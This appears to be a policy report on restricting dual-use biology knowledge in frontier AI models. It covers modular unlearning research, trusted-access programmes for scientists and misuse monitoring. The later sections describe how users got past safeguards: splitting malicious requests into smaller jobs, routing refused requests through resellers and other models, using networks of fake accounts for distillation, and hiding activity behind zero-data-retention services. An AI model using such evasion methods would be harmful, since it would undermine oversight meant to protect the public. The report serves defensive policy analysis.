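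The alarm is appealing because it needs no second model to judge the first. A small classifier may fail to interpret a large model's output, but here the large model would reveal the subject by using the module for it. Wybitul calls this part of the proposal theoretical and says it needs testing in large models. The simpler version, in which ordinary classifiers assign answers to risk categories, is possible now and resembles what Anthropic does.

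Later experiments support the idea that a model can store specific knowledge in a removable part. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and routed the articles labelled as biology into a small reserved part of the network. After they removed that part, the model was worse at biology than models of the same general ability trained on filtered data. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6 percent. To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, they retrained the model on biology text. It needed 92 million words and word fragments to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million.

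A developer will never label every relevant document correctly, and gradient routing also handles unlabelled text better than filtering does. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, yet after removal the model was only as good at Spanish as if it had learned from less than 1 percent of that unlabelled text. Labelled examples make the reserved part of the model good at Spanish, and after that unlabelled Spanish mostly changes the same part.

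Roland and colleagues, from the research company AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, came closer to a usable gate. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language to a model with 800 million parameters. Training on virology text always updated the virology module, and updated the shared parameters half the time. Updating the shared parameters more often makes the model better at the subject but separates the subject less well from the rest of the model. During training on general text, they sometimes switched on a random module so that the model would work well with or without the modules.

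With all texts labelled, the method worked about as well as training five separate models on filtered data, and used roughly the computing power needed to train one. LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons trained on top of a model that had never seen the restricted subjects, did about as well. But the modules worked better when several were on at once, and much better when half the training data had no labels. In that last test, the model with its modules removed predicted text on the restricted subjects about as well as a standard model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering or adapters. Even at 60 percent, the model was far from ignorant of those subjects, although some of its performance probably reflects a general command of language.

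The trends up to 5 billion parameters were encouraging, but each result at the two largest sizes comes from a single training run. Roland and colleagues haven't shown that the separation survives at frontier scale, or after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can help someone carry out a project. The provider switches the researchers' modules on for a particular deployment. Because the modules have no learned mechanism that activates virology when a question calls for it, they don't work as Wybitul's alarm. The experiments therefore support the idea that knowledge can be made removable, but the automatic credential check is still a proposal.

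If modules work at frontier scale, a developer could also delete the dual-use ones before releasing an open-weight model. This would help because access controls don't work once anyone can download the model. But Roland and colleagues tested resistance to only a small amount of retraining, and they expect that someone with much more data or computing power would recover part of what the developer removed.

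### Limits on volume and connected tools

A provider can also limit how much work a model does for a user, or which databases and programs the model can use. Users can still draw on the model's knowledge under these limits, so the limits work better against misuse that requires prolonged help than against misuse that depends on a single answer.

Redwood Research assumes that a bioterrorist would need hundreds or thousands of answers. If monitors have a 5 percent chance of catching each misuse query, they have a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching the user at least once over 100 queries, but only a 40 percent chance over 10. A cap that forces users to spread their questions over months would give reviewers time to act, and the proposed higher price would discourage heavy use.

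The calculation treats each query as a separate chance of detection, but if an attacker's questions all look like ordinary research, the monitors may miss every one for the same reason. Redwood also admits that a few exceptionally good answers might be enough for an attacker, though it thinks this less likely. Caps also penalise scientists who use the model to process large amounts of data, and they do little if a user can easily open more accounts.

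Connected tools let a model do research as well as discuss it. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) describes an app that gives the model more than 60 ready-made skills and connections for fields such as genomics. A provider could offer literature searches to everyone and reserve molecular design tools for verified users. OpenAI has restricted the model rather than the tools. Its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a life-science plugin that connects to more than 50 public databases and tools. Anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's general models, but only eligible organisations can use it with GPT-Rosalind.

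That seems sensible for public databases, which users can search themselves. Many design tools are public too, including those Mythos used for its proteins, so withholding the connection mostly slows a skilled user down. It would matter more to a novice who can't install the tools or interpret their output. The case for restricting a tool is strongest when the provider runs it itself and no comparable version is available elsewhere.

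### How wide must the gate be?

All of these designs except a simple cap on volume require someone to decide which science to restrict. For a classifier, they decide which requests to flag. For filtering or gradient routing, they decide which texts to label, and that decision is much harder to change after training.

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues used a narrow filter that removed only articles labelled as biology, and the model still learned some biology from articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. With a wider filter that removed those articles too, the model learned less biology but also lost much of the neighbouring science. With gradient routing, it learned less biology than with the narrow filter and kept more medicine and chemistry than with the wider one. So developers may be able to separate subjects more finely than by removing whole articles, although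 a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia is weak evidence about frontier models.

Some beneficial and harmful uses rely on the same science, so a more precise classifier won't separate them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Restricting access to toxicology would hinder work on similar drugs, but leaving it open would let anyone use the same knowledge of how toxins affect the body to cause harm.

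Anthropic's restrictions were very broad at first, and it later narrowed them. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests, mainly by allowing health and educational questions that had been restricted as a safety margin. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 can't yet replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, but it is somewhat uncertain of this, so it still restricts dual-use research. This is defensible as a temporary precaution, but it becomes harder to defend the longer legitimate researchers have to wait for another way to get access.

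Even if harmless answers help less the further their subject is from the dangerous one, providers still have to find out how far restrictions need to extend. Immunology may be closely related to one dangerous task and only distantly related to another, and providers can't tell which from the way universities divide subjects into departments. They would need to test how much answers from each neighbouring field help with the dangerous work.

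A broad restriction burdens researchers less if the provider sends restricted requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them, since the vaccine researcher at least gets an answer from Opus 5. Approving researchers quickly would reduce the burden further. A provider could also use more than two levels, such as requiring only a verified identity for some neighbouring fields and an institution's backing for advanced virology. Scientists whose projects span those fields would need approval for each, and a question about an immune response to a virus might fall under two sets of rules.

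## Which providers already vet scientists, and on what terms?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all offer some scientists access that the public doesn't get. The programmes are new. OpenAI launched its life-science model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, and Anthropic had enrolled its first life scientists by September. OpenAI has published much more of its terms than the other two. OpenAI mostly vets an organisation and relies on it to choose and supervise the people who use the model, much as *Know Your Scientist* proposed for protein design tools.

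### Cheaper access to the same models

Several offers to scientists resemble trusted access programmes but don't lift any restrictions on the models. The Claude team plan for scientists provides 10,000 seats for a year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which have five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. Anthropic verifies the head of each laboratory, but a verified virologist gets no more help with virology than any other customer. Anthropic says biologists and chemists will stay on its Opus-class models for now, because Fable still blocks professional biology and drug development queries.

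Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives up to $50,000 in credits per project, and each application goes through a biosecurity assessment. The assessment makes sense because the credits pay for heavy use of models that already have a good deal of biological knowledge. A biologist who wins credits still needs Anthropic's separate access programme for life scientists to get past the biology classifiers. Scientists could easily miss this and mistake a successful application for a clearance.

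OpenAI has a similar offer for academics in general. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires applicants to be research faculty or postdocs at an eligible institution and to have published relevant research in the past three years. Biology and chemistry are among the eligible fields. A recent publication is decent evidence that someone is a working scientist, but an approved researcher's lab still has to apply separately for access to GPT-Rosalind.

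### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic described the Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1. Participants use Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research, and the other safeguards stay on. Anthropic runs a separate programme for cybersecurity, so approval for biology presumably doesn't loosen the cyber restrictions.

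Anthropic developed the programme and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. The company didn't explain the government's role, which could range from suggesting participants to approving each one. At that point only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible", which suggests that Anthropic doesn't decide alone whom to admit.

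The September announcement promised that enrolment for scientists would open "soon" but gave no admission criteria or number of participants. Without a starting figure, outsiders can't easily tell how much the programme has grown. One sign of wider access came in October, when the UK government announced that its new biosecurity lab would get "trusted model access" from Anthropic. That would extend Anthropic's access for biologists beyond the United States, although the commitment doesn't mention Mythos or the verification programme.

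Security specialists got access earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in June that about 200 firms could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only cybersecurity initiative. By September, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was also taking applications. It gave defenders access to some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models.

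### Getting into GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind to US customers on its Enterprise plan, according to eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind*. The article named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and Novo Nordisk among the organisations in the rollout. By late November 2026, organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement could apply.

OpenAI's *Request access*, the application page for the research preview, sets three conditions. The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. It must also keep its systems secure, give access only to people with an approved need, and remove that access promptly when the need ends. After submitting the form, the applicant goes through a government ID check and supplies basic business information.

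The ID check resembles a bank's. The other conditions are closer to what a laboratory inspector might look for, but OpenAI reviews what the organisation submits and doesn't mention an inspection. A large drug company will already have most of these controls and could probably prove it with existing documents.

The person who applies must have authority to represent the organisation but needn't run its OpenAI account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a verified owner or administrator of the account must accept the terms and authorise activation after the review. This makes it harder for one employee to obtain access unnoticed, unless the applicant is also the administrator.

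OpenAI divides access into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes two models, GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation in the Discovery tier needs a further review to move up to Research. Scientists may therefore have approval to plan an experiment with OpenAI's models but not to use the most capable one.

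Surprisingly, OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, and it gives no reason. Perhaps it trusts organisations in the Research tier more because they have passed a more demanding review. That would be reasonable if the main worry is applicants who lie, but less reassuring if it is a dishonest employee at a respectable institute, who would have more capable models and less monitoring.

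The vetting for GPT-Rosalind has to be good because the model will refuse few requests from scientists. According to *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for one version, OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and relies on trusted access as the primary safeguard. A false name that got through the review would be a much bigger problem than one on an account for OpenAI's general models, which refusal training still protects.

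### What happens inside an approved organisation

Approval covers internal work by authorised staff. An organisation may not share its credentials or let outsiders reach the model through its products, agents or services. Without this rule, an approved company could resell access to people OpenAI had never checked. API access, which lets an organisation build the model into its own software, requires separate approval.

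Administrators decide which colleagues can use GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI advises them to leave the model off for ordinary members and switch it on through a special role for approved users. An employee with more than one role can use the model if any of those roles includes it, even if another has it switched off. OpenAI therefore tells administrators to review every role a person holds, so that they don't give an unapproved colleague access by accident.

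As an extra precaution, GPT-6 Rosalind Research stays off by default in Enterprise workspaces for a two-week preview. During the preview, administrators can switch it on for approved users and decide who should have it afterwards. At universities, approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to every department that uses the same email domain.

Approval also doesn't change the organisation's data arrangements, so it does not switch on zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. OpenAI doesn't train its models on enterprise customers' data by default, but it may still keep that data.

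### The contract for OpenAI's general models

Organisations that don't need GPT-Rosalind can apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers OpenAI's general models. The contract for this programme is public and shows in more detail what OpenAI expects of a customer.

OpenAI requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission. The approved uses range from vaccine development and genomics to regulatory work and supervised teaching, but each customer may do only the work described in its approved application. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time, and customers must report any material change to the information in their application. Making a false statement or failing to report such a change is a breach of contract.

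Customers are asked to confirm on the form that they have a channel for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insider threats, such as periodic access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and dividing sensitive duties so that nobody holds all of them. They must also name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. If they suspect unauthorised access or misuse, they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

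OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the published terms include no way to appeal. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim as a result, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this.

This liability gives universities a stronger incentive to vouch carefully. A university lawyer who reads these terms will have a reason to ask how the biology department chooses its users. The reporting duty works less well, because an organisation that reports its own lapse may lose access to the programme. If OpenAI would not otherwise have noticed the lapse, the organisation could be tempted to stay quiet.

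### Biodefence projects and university laboratories

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 for teams building defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. The programme gives these teams access to GPT-Rosalind and pays for their use of it. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams, small and medium-sized companies, and other qualified research groups can apply. Eligible subjects include outbreak modelling, surveillance for new diseases, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines.

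Applicants explain what they will build, who is involved, why AI is useful for the work, and how they will make the results available to others. The form also covers responsible use and biosecurity, security and access controls, and the team's readiness. Each answer is limited to 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words, so reviewers start with a fairly short account. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive. It doesn't give detailed feedback on those it turns down, but teams may revise and resubmit.

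Some of these terms may be hard to reconcile. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results as widely as possible. That suits software for predicting hospital admissions, but some work on countermeasures could produce findings that a cautious biologist wouldn't want to publish. OpenAI also wants teams to build tools that other people will use, while its general rules for GPT-Rosalind don't allow customer-facing products. A team could perhaps use the model to build a tool that runs without it, but neither of OpenAI's pages about the biodefence programme explains which tools count as customer-facing products.

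The programme accepts qualified applicants worldwide, giving it the widest geographical reach of those with published terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announced access for selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using OpenAI's tools in work on medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a protein-engineering platform, and CEPI is getting access for its work on vaccines.

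The Rosalind Academic Plan followed in October 2026. It is for laboratories at US universities, and the head of the lab or a designated lead applies. Approved labs get free seats, but no API access or API credits. The plan has its own rules on eligibility, verification and data, and the enterprise privacy arrangements don't automatically apply. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the lab goes through the university's administrator instead. An ordinary Business subscription doesn't include GPT-Rosalind, so labs can't buy one to avoid the application.

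### Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier AI to strengthen the country's defences against disease. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to *Great Britain: Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the government's text. Its first tasks are to help detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

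The companies are contributing mostly in kind. OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic is giving up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will provide its models and expertise.

Google DeepMind has made a weaker promise. Its scientists will work with the lab on research, and the company "will look to provide" trusted access to frontier Gemini models and specialised science models, but it has not committed to a date or a sum. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government is also spending 65 million euros on countermeasures against pathogens. The article gives all its sums in euros, though the government's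 figures for the lab are in pounds.

For the AI companies, the lab is a customer to vet. The lab plans to work with universities and companies, so it could give other British scientists access to the restricted models if the providers allow it. OpenAI's usual terms for GPT-Rosalind would not let the lab share the model with outsiders.

Google DeepMind also works with scientists directly. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported in July that the company was expanding access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), published the same day, said the company was giving trusted researchers its latest AI systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. The company counted more than 15 partnerships over the previous year, but did not say what conditions researchers must meet to be trusted.

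It is also unclear whether these researchers get a Gemini model with looser biology safeguards. Most of the systems the company describes are specialised, such as AlphaGenome, which predicts how stretches of DNA function, and AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities and security* gives British researchers "priority access" to both, which may mean only that they get the tools sooner than others. Google DeepMind's arrangements therefore look more like research partnerships than like the programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic, which vet users in order to lift a known restriction.

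### The terms compared

The table covers programmes that offer scientists more capability, whether or not they also lower the price. "Undisclosed" means the term is missing from the provider's announcement or application page, though it may appear in participants' contracts.

| Programme | Who may apply | What they must prove | What it unlocks | What the provider or customer monitors | How access ends | Countries |
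|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals; general enrolment not yet open in September 2026 | Undisclosed | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | US organisations at first; others planned |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations doing biology research | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, a purpose that fits the institution | Approved biology work on general models; exact change in safeguards undisclosed | Customer oversees its users; OpenAI's own monitoring undisclosed | OpenAI may suspend or end it at its discretion | Undisclosed |
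| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind, Research and Discovery | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements | Public benefit, governance, security, a government ID | Specialised biology models; the newest only in Research | Stricter in Discovery; details undisclosed | Customer must remove users promptly; OpenAI's own grounds undisclosed | US at launch; present list undisclosed |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and company teams | Public benefit, a credible plan, responsible use, security | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Worldwide |
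| OpenAI: Rosalind Academic Plan | Heads of laboratories or designated leads | Eligibility under the plan's own verification rules | GPT-Rosalind without the API | Plan has its own data terms | Lab head controls members' access | US universities |
| Google DeepMind's offer to the UK lab | The AI Biosecurity Lab | Undisclosed | Possibly frontier Gemini and science models | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | UK |
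| Google DeepMind: bioresilience partnerships | Trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations | Undisclosed | The company's latest AI systems | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The providers disclose the most about who may apply and the least about monitoring. They have good reason to keep the exact triggers for a review secret, since a dishonest user could avoid them. They have less reason to withhold who reads scientists' prompts or how a wrongly suspended laboratory regains access, because this information would help honest applicants decide whether to join and would be of little use to an attacker.

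### The three vaccine researchers apply

The postdoc, the independent researcher and the company founder who wanted to work on a cattle vaccine would have quite different experiences with these programmes. Suppose all three live in the United States and choose OpenAI.

The postdoc can't apply alone. Either the head of the lab must apply for the Academic Plan, or the university's administrator must request access under an existing Enterprise agreement. If the postdoc moved to a university in Brazil, the Academic Plan would no longer be available. The postdoc could apply for Rosalind Biodefense if OpenAI considered a cattle disease a public health matter, which might depend on whether people can catch it.

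Independent researchers have the fewest options. Trusted Access for Biology Research requires a verifiable affiliation, and GPT-Rosalind is for organisations. They might get access by joining a qualified team on a biodefence project. Anthropic describes Mythos as a model for vetted "individuals and organizations", so its programme may eventually admit them, but the first participants came from organisations.

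The founder can sign a Business agreement, pass the ID check and describe a project with an obvious benefit. Governance is harder, because OpenAI wants controls against insider misuse and a named person accountable for safety and oversight. In a three-month-old company, that person may well be the founder, who would then be responsible for monitoring their own use of the model.

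## Can monitoring find misuse among harmless-looking prompts?

Founders' monitoring of their own model use offers no protection if they are dishonest, so the provider has to monitor it too. An honest vaccine researcher and a dishonest one would ask much the same questions, so single prompts reveal little. The provider has a better chance of finding misuse if it looks at many prompts together.

### How far out the provider looks

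A classifier that reads single messages catches people who openly ask for something prohibited, but this is not always enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian user who was building spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user divided the project into smaller jobs.

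Reading the whole conversation helps detect misuse split across several prompts, but not when every conversation looks innocent. In April 2026 an app company in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and according to Anthropic, neither the deception nor how the company made money from it was visible in any exchange.

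An account's history can reveal what a person is working towards. A procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all of which an office worker might need. Over time, the requests showed an effort to buy restricted European goods through other countries, apparently for Russian government and defence customers.

A provider can uncover the organisation behind a group of accounts by looking for things they have in common, such as how their owners pay or connect. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for armed drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work, so nobody could have learned about the drones from those eight alone. However, linking them also brought much harmless work into a weapons investigation.

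Even a provider that links all its own accounts can't see what the same people do on other services. One reseller platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so each company had only part of the record. Anthropic currently shares findings with other AI companies case by case. The shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues want would make this sharing routine, at least for users whom one company has already banned. But the more widely companies link and share records, the more information they keep and combine about people who have done nothing wrong.

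### From a signal to a referral

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate safeguards. The classifiers can stop an answer before the user reads it, while offline monitoring reviews past activity. Its automated signals give a person reason to look at the account but don't prove misuse.

One of Anthropic's biology cases illustrates the later stages. In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. The proposed research would have altered the virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Reviewers noticed that the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic opened an investigation because of this combination, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

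The investigators found that the requests came through the reseller platform, which served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. A classifier that only blocked the requests would have prevented the answers but left the platform undiscovered.

After a review, a provider can restrict the account, close it or ask for more information. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, its systems can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Applying KYC only to people already under suspicion spares most users the check but lets a banned user try to return under another name. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and the research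 continued, with Claude later helping to edit some of it.

Anthropic itself chose to inform the authorities. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that no US law required the company to build the classifier or publish the cases. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for doing both but called it bad news that such efforts were voluntary.

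Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it found through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. Outsiders can't infer from that figure how many other accounts deserved a ban, or how many innocent accounts the investigators had to review first.

### Distillation through fake accounts

The largest operations in Anthropic's report involve distillation (training a model on another model's answers) rather than weapons. Distillation requires an enormous number of answers, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic says seven Chinese AI companies ran covert distillation campaigns against its models, generally through networks of accounts that used false identities or stolen credentials.

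Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba and counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 a day per account. Few people use a chatbot that much, but automated software might.

Other campaigns would be much harder to notice from one account. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period it passed on almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. If Moonshot spread them evenly, that was fewer than six requests per account per day. An investigator would have had little reason to suspect any one of these accounts, but much more reason to suspect the connected network.

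When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. To make distillation harder and less useful, it has also introduced classifiers that detect large-scale copying and has limited how much of the model's reasoning users can see.

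These attributions are Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. Distillation also matters for misuse because the copy doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation could contribute to dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. But in the January 2026 research on open-weight models, harmless-looking answers helped less the further they were from the dangerous subject. Both results could be right, because training on millions of exchanges may improve a model's general reasoning. If so, restricting biology answers would do little against distillation on this scale, and the provider would have to rely on finding the accounts doing it.

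Distillation is easier to detect than weapons work because it requires so many answers from the model. A single scientist with a harmful project would need a tiny fraction as many and might use only one account.

### Five biology cases and their critics

The chikungunya application was one of five cases in which, according to Anthropic, scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

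In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the whole project ran on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers limited the help the researcher got, but it took an investigation to find out what the project was.

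The classifiers mostly let the other three projects through. A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block the request, whose stated aim was to understand how to weaken such a virus. The last two researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, not to restrict experts working on new molecules. In these three cases Anthropic could only ban accounts after Claude had helped, although Gounder's subtitle credits the company with blocking "five concerning chats".

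The toxin cases are limited evidence about monitoring because Anthropic closed those accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries, not because of the toxins. A scientist in France who did the same work under their own name wouldn't have broken that rule, so Anthropic would have had to decide whether the research itself was acceptable, a judgement it describes as very difficult.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". Even in this narrowed search, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

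Outside experts disagreed sharply about the five cases. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, had reviewed the report before its release. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, a much stronger claim than Anthropic's own.

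Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All the pathogens were existing public health threats, so studying them wasn't suspicious in itself, and armies fund research on infectious diseases partly to protect their own troops. To judge a project, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, its funding and other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity said the users could have been legitimate scientists getting around regional blocks to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

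In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson notes that few virologists commented publicly and quotes one who did, Marc Eloit, formerly of the Institut Pasteur. Eloit saw nothing in the cases that scientists couldn't have done without AI, but added that AI puts such protocols within reach of more people, which raises the risk of misuse. Wain-Hobson also reports that Kristian Andersen told *Science* the work was "just basic research", but objects that all five users tried to hide their identity and get around the safeguards, which conscientious researchers wouldn't do.

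His objection is weaker than it looks. Anyone who uses Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has to conceal something, whatever they are working on. But the regional block doesn't explain why a toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports for a national research programme. The researcher might have been protecting unpublished results, or might have known the work would worry people.

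The cases are good evidence that investigators can connect an account to an institution and find dual-use research that the classifiers allowed. They are much weaker evidence that monitoring finds misuse, because nobody has established that any of the five was misuse. The information that Koblentz lists as missing is close to what a trusted access programme would collect before a scientist sent the first prompt.

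### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector mostly raises false alarms when the thing it looks for is very rare. Anthropic's report gives numbers for bans, accounts and exchanges but not for missed cases or false alarms, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 90 percent of the malicious users and 1 percent of the others. It will therefore flag 90 malicious users and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 0.9 percent of flagged users (90 of 10,089) will be malicious.

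Now suppose the provider runs the same detector on a vetted group of 20,000 people, five of whom are malicious. For the last row of the table, suppose the provider can also reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent.

| Users (invented numbers) | Malicious users | Innocent users wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 members of the public | 100 | 1% | 90 | About 10,000 | About 0.9% |
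| 20,000 vetted users | 5 | 1% | 4.5 on average | About 200 | About 2% |
| 20,000 vetted users | 5 | 0.1% | 4.5 on average | About 20 | About 18% |

If each alarm took an hour to review, one person would need more than five years to review the alarms in the first row, about five weeks for the second, and about three days for the third. Vetting therefore makes human review practical, mainly because the group is smaller.

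The odds are better in the second row because the example assumes that one vetted user in 4,000 is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 among the public. That could happen if people who plan misuse are especially keen to get the restricted capabilities. But good vetting should lower the proportion of malicious users, which would make a larger share of the alarms false. If the vetted group had one malicious user instead of five, the detector would raise 0.9 true alarms on average and still about 200 false ones.

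The third row depends on lowering the false-alarm rate, which vetting could also help with. When an anonymous user asks a long series of questions about viruses, the provider can't tell whether that is normal for them. If it knows that the user runs a virology laboratory, it can expect those questions and look for requests that don't fit the laboratory's work. We don't know whether this would reduce false alarms tenfold. Vetted biologists also do more work that resembles misuse than the public does, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of the public might wrongly flag a much larger share of them.

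Vetting also gives reviewers a second source of information. Suppose they apply another check to all the alarms in the first row, and it also catches 90 percent of malicious users and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. If its errors are independent of the detector's, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. A second classifier reading the same prompts would do worse, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first. A call to the scientist's institution might come closer to this result, if the person who answers isn't involved in the misuse.

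Feldman and colleagues combine vetting with monitoring so that each can catch what the other misses. Combining them also saves reviewers' time. If the five malicious vetted users are among the original 100, another 95 are still using the general model, where the provider doesn't have enough reviewers to spend an hour on every alarm. The provider can respond to those alarms with an automatic fallback, which harms an innocent user much less than a ban would, and keep its reviewers for the smaller group with access to the most dangerous capabilities.

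All these figures describe one round of checks. If the provider repeated the check every month with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and the errors were random, about 11 percent of innocent users would have at least one false alarm within a year. More likely, the check would flag the same virologists repeatedly.

### Monitoring without keeping the data

All of this requires a record of what users did. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider doesn't keep one, though Anthropic's *Zero data retention* lists exceptions for complying with the law and combating misuse. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so a reviewer might learn that a classifier had flagged an account but be unable to read the conversation it flagged.

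The chikungunya investigation ran into this problem because the reseller platform used a zero data retention service, which hid the content of its customers' requests. After the bans, the customers continued to reach Claude through partners with the same kind of arrangement.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of conversations with its newest models, starting with Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the change affected only organisations with zero data retention, because the company already kept consumers' conversations. Many of the affected customers accepted the security argument but found the rule hard to accommodate. Some handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports and must follow strict rules about who may see them.

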